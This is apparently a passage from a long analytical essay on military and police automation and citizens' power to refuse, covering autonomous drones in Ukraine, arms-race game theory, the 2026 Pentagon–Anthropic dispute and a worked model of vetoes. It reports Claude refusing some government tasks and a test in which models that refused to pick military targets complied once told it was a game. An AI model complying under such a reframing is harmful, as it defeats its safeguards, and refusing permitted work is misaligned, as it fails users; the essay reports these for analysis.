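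In June 2026 Fedorov announced an interceptor whose maker had automated 95 percent of the interception process. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) describes an operator choosing a target with one click, then software launching the interceptor and guiding it to the target. In a large enough raid, even that click could cause delays. Removing people from air defence has little direct effect on citizens' leverage, because a weapon that hits only other aircraft doesn't threaten crowds. But the experience engineers gain from this work could help them build weapons that do threaten crowds.

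Cheap electronics have made autonomy affordable. A Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, can run image-recognition software aboard a drone. It starts at $249 and isn't covered by the US export controls on larger AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers offer used ones. Money still limits how many drones an army can buy. Brovdi says his forces have only 14 percent of what they would need for a full campaign in Crimea. Ukrainian factories could make the drones, he says, but money from allies arrives late.

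Neither side keeps an advantage for long, because each copies the other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts the Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drones hit between January and mid-September, including over 500 in August. By late November, Ukraine's claimed total had passed 4,000. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022. The figures may differ because crews can repair some of the damaged robots. Even the lower figure means that Russia has adopted ground robots on a large scale.

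### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby block of flats and exploded close to people taking shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian officers and experts concluded that no pilot had guided the drone.

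Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, describes the experts' evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

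Operators apparently chose to attack that petrol station and left the drone's software to pick the exact target there, probably the propane tanks. That makes this a borderline case of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. But software that can find a gas tank at one petrol station could probably search a whole district for gas tanks if its operators set it to do so.

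Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicizing the worst of Russia's weapons, and their evidence has gaps. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, but the article showed none from the drone that killed people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would prove little by itself, since a drone might be following a programmed route. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. The code is the most persuasive evidence, but accepting it requires trusting the experts who read it.

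Ukraine is developing the same capability. Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

### Whether a person must approve each target

Governments outside the war are reconsidering their rules. British defence officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a brief report that draws on the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. The official's argument depends only on what Britain expects its enemies to do, and if Britain acted on it, Russian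 officials could make the same argument about Britain.

The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and makes senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. But it doesn't require a person to approve every target. Semafor reports that the United States is pushing for fully autonomous weapons, though a senior special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI directs violence only where the military intends it.

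The Pentagon has also increased its spending. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023 with a budget of about $500 million a year, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but fell well short. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time they had their own budget category. Its separate Drone Dominance programme set aside about $1 billion for several hundred thousand small attack drones. Humans can stay in control of a larger drone fleet by piloting it, but an army with more drones than trained pilots has a reason to let software take over.

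Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that over 70 states backed negotiations on a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons, ahead of a United Nations review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A treaty can restrain rival states only if breaking it brings them no net advantage.

### Why rivals automate when both would rather not

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep human approval of targets or automate it. If both keep it, each scores 10. Automating lowers a state's score by 2, to account for the expense, the accidents and the risk that somebody seizes control of the machines. A state that automates alone also gains 5 points from its military advantage, and its rival loses 5. These numbers are invented. In each cell of the table, A's score comes first.

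| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A automates | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 13 by automating and 10 by keeping it too. If B automates, A scores 8 by automating and 5 by keeping human approval. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 8 each, although both would get 10 if they both kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

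Verification can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the two states sign a treaty, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat before its weapons give it an advantage. The other state then automates too, and both score 8. A state that cheats while its rival complies can expect

13(1 − q) + 8q = 13 − 5q.

This is less than 10 if q is above 0.6. If inspectors catch four cheats in five, cheating brings an expected score of 9, so a state that trusts its rival to comply will comply too. But a state that expects its rival to cheat still scores 8 by cheating and only 7.4 by complying. Inspections can therefore preserve restraint between states that already expect it of each other, but they can't create that expectation by themselves.

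States would not need to trust each other to hold back if automating alone brought a small enough advantage. If it gained a state only 1 and set its rival back by 1, a state that automated alone would score 9, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. A state that held back while its rival automated would also score 9, more than the 8 it would get by following. Neither state would therefore automate, whatever it expected the other to do. Zaporizhzhia's defenders are trying to reduce the advantage. They have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Control links that are harder to jam would also reduce it, because piloted drones could then do more of what autonomous ones do.

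Verification looks harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a crew could fly a drone manually during an inspection and install targeting software the next day. Ukrainian experts could read the Russian code only because the drones had come down in their territory with unencrypted computers. Catching 60 percent of cheats before they gain an advantage would be difficult.

The table also leaves out what a ruler might gain at home. A ruler who fears his own army may welcome soldiers who can't refuse orders. If automation itself added 1 to his payoff instead of subtracting 2, he would automate even if it gave him no advantage over his rival, and he would have no reason to sign a treaty. He could still tell the public that the foreign threat had forced him to automate.

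### What slows automation down

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that the conditions that make AI successful in business are mostly missing in war. AI makes prediction easier, in the sense of filling in missing information, such as the chance of rain or what a photograph shows. It can't decide whether somebody should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much they mind getting wet. Easier prediction therefore makes good data and human judgement more valuable, but both are hard to obtain in war. Each war is different, enemies deliberately change their methods, and people on the same side disagree about their goals. If AI speeds up war, conditions will also change faster, which makes the software's training less useful.

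He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Other military software became reliable only after programmers had repaired it in the field, but a missile war would be over within 90 minutes.

Lindsay expects military AI to work best where an organization already has settled procedures for a well-defined problem. He sees more uses for it, though less glamorous ones, in logistics, administration and intelligence than in combat. An army might therefore automate its supply depots and staff offices before command in battle. Ukraine's robots partly fit this pattern. Most of their missions are supply runs, but pilots still control many of the robots. The American military's Maven software, which according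 to Moffett helps generate over 1,000 targets a day, also speeds up staff work.

Moffett's account of an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 supports Lindsay's point about data. The strike killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the military's records still listed the school as part of a neighbouring compound years after the two had separated, and officials blamed the outdated data rather than the technology.

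Automating staff work first could still weaken a safeguard against coups, because staff officers see plans before anyone carries them out and can warn a court or a newspaper.

Lindsay's argument doesn't rule out automating some combat jobs. Shooting down a drone or finding a gas tank is a narrow task with a clear result, and a long war produces plenty of video for training software to do it. He also wrote before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, so his view that judgement will remain human is less secure than it was in 2023. He could be right about which military jobs AI will take first but wrong about how long people will keep the others.

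Infantry remain hard to replace because somebody has to hold the ground. After the assault at Lyptsi, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* concluded that no company had yet made a product that could replace human soldiers. The defeat of the 28 robots near Lyman suggests this is still true. A machine that stays in a trench needs power, ammunition and repairs, and people have to provide most of them.

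States with plenty of recruits are under less pressure to automate. Palladium argues that Russia can mobilize men more easily than it can get advanced electronics, and so may choose to do without the best robots. Russia's behaviour only partly supports this, since it has lost thousands of ground robots and, according to Ukraine, began testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. More recruits don't stop the enemy from jamming a drone's radio link, and Russia can evidently get the small computers that autonomous drones need. A large supply of men may therefore delay replacing infantry more than it delays replacing drone pilots.

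### From the battlefield to the street

Some of the abilities armies are developing would transfer easily to policing. A drone that can follow a soldier through a wood can also follow a demonstrator through a park. Police patrol is mostly watching, which drones can do, and some American forces already send them to emergency calls ahead of officers. The ability to kill with machines transfers too. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

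Arresting people is much harder for machines. Police have to restrain someone who resists, without killing them, then search them and take them to a cell. Ukraine's robots mostly carry loads or destroy things. Crowd control involves telling frightened people from violent ones, leaving the crowd a way out and using no more force than necessary. A drone can drop tear gas, but it can't negotiate with a march's organizers. A long occupation also needs interpreters, informers and officials.

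These limits would hinder a coup less than an attempt to break a strike. A usurper may only need to keep loyal troops out of the capital for a few days, and drones that destroy vehicles on the approach roads might be enough. Drones would not have helped Kapp find a typist or run the trams. They could find and kill strike leaders, which might frighten some people back to work. But a ruler whose machines can watch and kill, but not arrest, has few options between tolerating a protest and massacring the protesters.

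Remote control would also give him a wider choice of recruits. Unlike Bahrain's foreign police, drone pilots could work from another city or even another country, and would never have to meet the people they were watching.

Existing laws restrict some of this. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home. But the Insurrection Act gives the president a broad exception, and neither law stops police from buying drones. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the 1878 law by using troops in Los Angeles. By then the troops had been there nearly three months, and the government appealed, so a court may be too slow to stop a coup.

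State and city rules on armed police robots vary. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less lethal ones. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later after a public outcry. Some AI companies also limit by contract how governments may use their products.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies if police use a military system for law enforcement. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack.

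An international ban on autonomous weapons might not protect citizens from their own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons concern armed conflict. Unless a treaty also covered policing, a government could sign it and still use autonomous weapons against its own people, subject to any limits in domestic and human rights law.

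## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI

Laws and treaties can limit what a government does with armed machines, and so can the companies that make the software. In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to supply its software for certain uses in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's language model, Claude, can carry out tasks such as writing software, and American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024.

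Software like this lets fewer people do the work of a military staff. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that one analyst at Booz Allen, a government contractor, used an Anthropic model to review eight working computer systems for security flaws in 12 days. Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months. If one analyst could do the work of ten in choosing targets, nine fewer people would see the target list and be able to object to it, and the supplier might be one of the few left who could.

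### Two exclusions and a deadline

The Pentagon was satisfied with Anthropic at first. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and memos. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

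That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that these threats contradicted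 each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

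### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the company's right to free speech. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

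But the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the other designation during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reconciles the rulings by explaining that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority in Washington held that Anthropic's training could restrict what the military did with Claude, and that the company's motives made no difference.

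Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

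The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the Washington ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government, and by 1 December Anthropic had opened its latest cybersecurity model to approved security teams at American public bodies.

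Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still completed one of the largest stock-market listings in history on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could evidently afford to refuse because it had plenty of other customers, but a smaller company that sold mainly to the military might not have survived the exclusion.

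### Who should decide

The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank that former Trump officials founded, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software that military missions depend on. The majority in Washington likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

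The Pentagon also worried about whether commanders could rely on the software during an operation. The appeals court noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California court examined one such case, at the government's public health agency, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted only to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

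A supplier's leverage doesn't necessarily serve citizens. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help defend an ally, or ask for more money in the middle of a war. Palladium describes the Pentagon and SpaceX haggling over the subscription for controlling drones during the 2026 war with Iran, after which each drone cost twice as much.

Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them. He says they may one day be critical for national defence, and he offered to help improve them. He also argues that surveillance law is out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. A promise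 to obey the law does little to protect citizens from surveillance that the law already allows.

According to Business Today, he has also warned that soldiers can question or refuse unlawful orders, but one leader or a very small group could control an army of 10 million drones. Forethought's coup scenario describes the same danger. The danger would remain even if the drones became perfectly reliable, so this warning supports a more lasting restriction than his argument about today's technology does.

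Congress could resolve much of the disagreement by writing both exclusions into law. "Any lawful use" would then rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and elected politicians would have made the decision. Until Congress does so, Anthropic's restrictions fill a gap in the law, but only as long as the company's management chooses to keep them.

### A supplier's refusal and a soldier's

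A handful of executives decided what Anthropic would sell, whereas thousands of soldiers may have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. This made refusing easier for Amodei in one respect, because he didn't have to guess whether thousands of others would join him. But it also means a government has very few people to win over, frighten or replace if it wants to overcome a supplier's refusal.

Competitors can replace a supplier that refuses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but Anthropic could have stopped the Pentagon's plans only if every other capable company had also refused. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A commander can also replace a soldier who refuses, but may have to do so within minutes, with soldiers from units that have heard about the first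 refusal. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself six months to replace Claude and, according to CNBC, kept using it to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

A supplier also has to refuse before it knows what the orders will be, whereas a soldier in a square can see that the people in front of him are unarmed. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it can't change a model or shut it down once the military has installed it. The company relied on its contract to exclude the two uses from the Pentagon's version of Claude. If a commander broke the contract, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a leak or a newspaper, if at all.

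An American operation abroad showed how little a supplier can do once its software is in use. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. The court record contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

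A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can affect every machine that runs it, while a soldier who refuses withholds only their own service. The majority in Washington relied on this point, reasoning that the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic would decide how to train them.

### Google's staff and the other suppliers

*AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, lists seven companies that had accepted "any lawful use" of their AI for classified work: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI accepted the clause but says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military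 Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei, a competitor, called OpenAI's originally announced safeguards "safety theater". The value of such safeguards depends on their exact wording and on who decides whether a particular use violates them.

Some Google employees tried to stop the company from agreeing. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 100 of them asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing domestic mass surveillance and machines that kill without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked the company's chief executive to refuse all classified work, but Google still signed the agreement.

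An earlier protest by Google employees ended the company's work on a Pentagon programme but did not stop the programme. After many employees opposed Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let its contract lapse in 2019. The software company Palantir took over the work, and Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Claude in classified settings.

Staff at the British arm of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, have since voted to unionize. They want an independent ethics body, a commitment not to build technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google could still go ahead with a project that an employee refused if it found someone else to do the work.

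### Will AI workers keep their leverage?

Lovely argues that AI researchers have more leverage now than they will later. Companies compete for them with enormous pay packages because few people can train the best models. But these researchers are trying to build AI that can do AI research. If they succeed, companies can buy computer chips instead of hiring researchers, and the researchers will lose their leverage before most other workers do.

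The DeepMind union's plans show how this could happen. If Google rejects its demands, members may hold "research strikes", in which they avoid work that would greatly improve products such as Gemini but keep making small updates so that managers don't notice. If such a strike would delay the next model by a year, Google would have a strong reason to negotiate, but it could wait if AI did most of the missing work and cut the delay to a month. A secret strike also puts no pressure on managers until they notice the slowdown and learn its cause.

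Even a successful strike would affect only future models. The military could keep using the models it already had, since it could run them without their makers' help. Strikers would therefore have more leverage over a government that needed the newest model than over one that could make do with older ones.

Researchers' leverage might grow before it shrinks, as wages do in the model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce. If every training run required the approval of a few dozen engineers, they could do more by refusing than a thousand colleagues could by signing a letter. A group that small would find it easier to agree on a plan, but would also be easier to buy off. Lovely writes that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after it raised their pay and share awards.

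Google's history suggests that AI isn't the only threat to this leverage. Employees helped end the company's part in Maven in 2019, but in 2024 it fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with Israel, and in 2026 it ignored the letters. Google still needed its researchers throughout, but it seems to have become more willing to do military work, which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has defended by pointing to geopolitical threats. Lovely, who has written a book urging people to stop companies from making human workers obsolete, tells researchers to act soon. His advice is sound even if full automation is many years away, because researchers can't know how long managers will keep listening to them.

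### What could replace a soldier's refusal

One proposal, which Forethought supports, is to train military AI to put the law above its commander. If a president ordered drones trained this way to surround the legislature, they would recognize the order as illegal and stay on the ground. Unlike a supplier, they could refuse at the moment of the order, and all refuse together. But they would depend on what people told them. A president could describe the legislators as armed rebels, or the operation as an exercise. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports a November 2026 test in which leading models, including Anthropic's, often picked out military targets on request. Some models that had refused complied after being told it was a game.

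A government could also buy its systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or hidden loyalty controlled them all. How much this helps depends on whether each system can work alone or all of them are needed. Suppose three companies each independently have an even chance of refusing to support an illegal drone operation. If any one of them can run the drones alone, the operation fails only if all three refuse, which is a one-in-eight chance. If the drones need software from all three, one refusal is enough, and the chance that the operation fails rises to seven in eight. Interchangeable suppliers, which the Pentagon wants, therefore make refusal less effective.

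Even with the safer design, the suppliers might not stay independent, because they all sell to the same customer. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the government can impose the same terms on all three companies, it can rule out refusals by any of them in advance.

The remaining proposal would require several people to authorize any large use of armed machines. A general, a judge and a senior member of the legislature might each hold a code, and the drones would not take off without all three. A leader planning a coup would then have to win over people who didn't owe him their jobs. But getting their approval takes time. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request exceptions to the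 two exclusions, and he considered this a serious risk to operations. An air-defence crew facing a jet drone would not have time to get a judge's approval. Armies would therefore want an emergency exemption, and a leader staging a coup would certainly claim to be facing an emergency. Legislators could limit the exemption to interceptors that can hit only other aircraft, which would cover the most urgent cases without giving the leader weapons to use against a crowd.

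## The orders compared in a worked example

The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because other companies were ready to replace it. Whether rulers could replace the people who refused also helps explain the other cases.

| Case | Functions that needed citizens | Who refused | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, 1920 | All three | Officials, the central bank, up to 12 million strikers and some officers | The coup collapsed within five days |
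| Mass armies and the end of conscription | Force and production; force needed fewer people after the draft ended | Few soldiers, though they might have held back in battle | Many states widened the vote in wartime and kept it after the draft |
| Tunisia and Bahrain, 2011 | Tunisia: all three. Bahrain: mainly administration | Tunisia: police, some soldiers and strikers. Bahrain: strikers and a few police | Tunisia's president fled; Bahrain's king stayed |
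| China, 2022 | Production, and police to make arrests | Protesters and some factory workers | The government dropped zero-Covid, which it was already loosening, and arrested some protesters |
| Automated administration in Australia and the United States | Administration, in part | Australia: very few officials. United States: some senior officials and technologists | Robodebt lasted four years; DOGE lost days at most |
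| Ukraine, since 2022 | All three | No organized refusal, but too few recruits | Robots took over many supply runs; most drones kept their pilots |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Force, through a software supplier | One company | The Pentagon moved to other suppliers |

None of these seven cases clearly shows a veto, where refusal in one function alone stops a government's plan. Moscow in 1991 came close, because the soldiers refused to attack while most of the country kept working. Kapp faced refusal from both officials and strikers and had nobody to replace them, whereas Bahrain's king had foreign police and oil money, and Australia's benefits department had software.

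The rulers also wanted different things, since Kapp needed a whole country to work for him and the Pentagon needed only a similar product from somebody else. None of the seven governments had machines that could run its army or its economy without people, so the cases can't show how automating in either order would end. A worked example can at least show what would have to be true for the order to matter.

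### Three thresholds

The numbers in this example are invented. At first, people do all the work in each function. The human share is the fraction they still do after machines have taken over the rest. The refusal rate is the fraction of these people who stop working, and spare capacity is the fraction of the work a ruler can lose and still get by. A function fails when

human share × refusal rate > spare capacity.

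Suppose spare capacity is 0.3 for force, 0.4 for administration and 0.2 for production. Administration has more than production because a government can put off issuing licences for longer than shops can go without deliveries. Suppose also that half the people in each function would refuse (a rate of 0.5). Before any automation, refusal stops half the work, which is more than any function can spare, so citizens start with a veto over all three.

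Once automation of a function begins, machines take over a fifth of its work each year. The veto ends when the human share multiplied by 0.5 has fallen to the spare capacity:

- Force: 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The human share falls to this level after two years.
- Administration: 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, after one year.
- Production: 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, after three years.

The ruler can therefore ignore a refusal by soldiers while people still do 60 percent of the soldiering. If force and administration go first, automation of both starts in year 0 and automation of production starts in year 5. If production goes first, its automation starts in year 0 and automation of the other two starts in year 5.

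| Veto | Ends, production first | Ends, force and administration first |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Administration | Year 6 | Year 1 |
| Force | Year 7 | Year 2 |

Citizens lose their last veto in year 7 or year 8, so the order hardly matters on this measure. The extra year arises because production has little spare capacity, so a strike remains effective until machines do 60 percent of the work.

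The years in between differ more. With production first, soldiers and officials each have a veto until year 6. With force and administration first, citizens depend on strikes alone from year 2 to year 8. A single veto is enough if it is secure, but the example so far assumes that losing one veto does not weaken the others.

### When losing one veto weakens another

Fewer workers may strike if they know that no soldier will hesitate to fire on them. Suppose the ruler can rely on machines for force from year 2, and only 0.2 of workers would then join a strike. People still do all the productive work, so a strike stops 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 of it, which is no more than the economy can spare. Citizens therefore lose their last veto in year 2, three years before the first machine replaces a worker.

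The result depends heavily on how many workers strike. If 0.3 of workers would still join, a strike stops 0.3 of production and succeeds. Strikes keep succeeding until the human share falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. Machines need about 1.7 years to take over the other third, so the veto ends in about year 6.7. One more striker in every ten workers therefore extends the veto by almost five years. Real strikes don't have such a sharp threshold, but they often depend on whether enough people expect enough others to join.

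Automating production first could also weaken refusal, because soldiers and officials might be more afraid of dismissal if there were hardly any other jobs. Suppose their refusal rate falls to 0.35 once production no longer depends on people, in year 3. Refusal by officials then stops 0.35 of administration, less than the 0.4 that can be spared, so their veto ends at once. Soldiers keep their veto at first, because 0.35 is more than the 0.3 of force that can be spared. Their veto ends when the human share of force falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.86. Machines start replacing soldiers in year 5 and bring the share down to that level in about year 5.7, when the last veto ends.

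| Assumption | Last veto ends, production first | Last veto ends, force and administration first |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Year 7 | Year 8 |
| Automated force cuts strike participation to 0.3 | Year 7 | Year 6.7 |
| Automated force cuts strike participation to 0.2 | Year 7 | Year 2 |
| Joblessness cuts refusal by soldiers and officials to 0.35 | Year 5.7 | Year 8 |

Each effect matters in only one of the orders. Fear of machines can't weaken the strike veto if production was automated first, because that veto is already gone. Likewise, joblessness can't make soldiers more obedient if the ruler no longer depends on them.

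If both effects are real, which order preserves the citizens' veto longer depends on how many workers are too frightened to strike. Automating force first preserves it longer if more than about 23 percent of workers would still strike. At that rate, the veto ends in year 5.7 under either order. If joblessness has no effect on soldiers, the threshold is a third of workers. Anyone who thinks automating force first is much more dangerous is therefore assuming either that armed machines would keep the great majority of people at work, or that a ruler could do something irreversible while strikes were his only obstacle.

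### Which effects the cases support

The German strikers of 1920 held out even when soldiers shot at them. But there were millions of strikers against the few thousand men holding Berlin, and an elected government was still issuing orders from Stuttgart. Bahrain's unions had none of these advantages. They called off their second strike six days after the crackdown, once officials had promised not to punish the strikers, so fear of losing a job may keep people at work as effectively as fear of being shot.

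Beraja and colleagues' estimates for China give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A larger stock of facial recognition reduced the effect of weather that tends to bring unrest by about a quarter, or by at least half when police combined it with good cameras. If strike participation fell in the same proportions, from 0.5 to 0.375 or 0.25, the last veto would end in year 7.3 or year 6. Both are much later than the collapse in year 2. But most of the incidents in the study weren't strikes, and the cameras were backed by human officers. Armed machines might frighten people more, or enrage them.

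Bahrain's strike might have failed even without the fear. In the example, a ruler with enough oil money to survive the loss of half the economy has a spare capacity of 0.5, so a strike by half the workforce can't stop him. Rulers can also increase spare capacity without automating anything, by stockpiling fuel or training substitutes.

The evidence that joblessness makes soldiers and officials obedient is weaker. Bahrain's foreign police depended on the king for their jobs, but they also had few relatives in the crowds, which could explain their obedience just as well. Unemployment was one of the main grievances in Tunisia, yet some police and soldiers there changed sides, perhaps because they had jobless brothers and cousins. Most of the officials in Canberra who could have stopped Robodebt kept quiet even though the job market had not collapsed.

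The Kapp Putsch suggests a better reason to expect fewer officials to refuse once production no longer needs people. If machines had kept the trams running, any officials who were waiting to see who would win might have gone over to Kapp. The refusal rate of 0.35 could therefore be about right even if no official worried about finding another job.

Automating one function can also make the automation of the next start sooner. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms released more commercial software after winning police contracts. If such a spillover caused the automation of production to start in year 3 instead of year 5, the last veto would end in year 6 instead of year 8. If the automation of all three functions started in year 0, the last veto would end in year 3.

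### Elections, allies, sabotage and legitimacy

Voters could change the timetable by electing a legislature that required people to keep doing more than 60 percent of police and army work. In the example, that would preserve the soldiers' veto indefinitely. The law would work only while somebody enforced it, so it would have to pass before a ruler could ignore the courts. If force were automated first, voters would still bring in most of the tax revenue, but a president who controlled the machines might not leave office.

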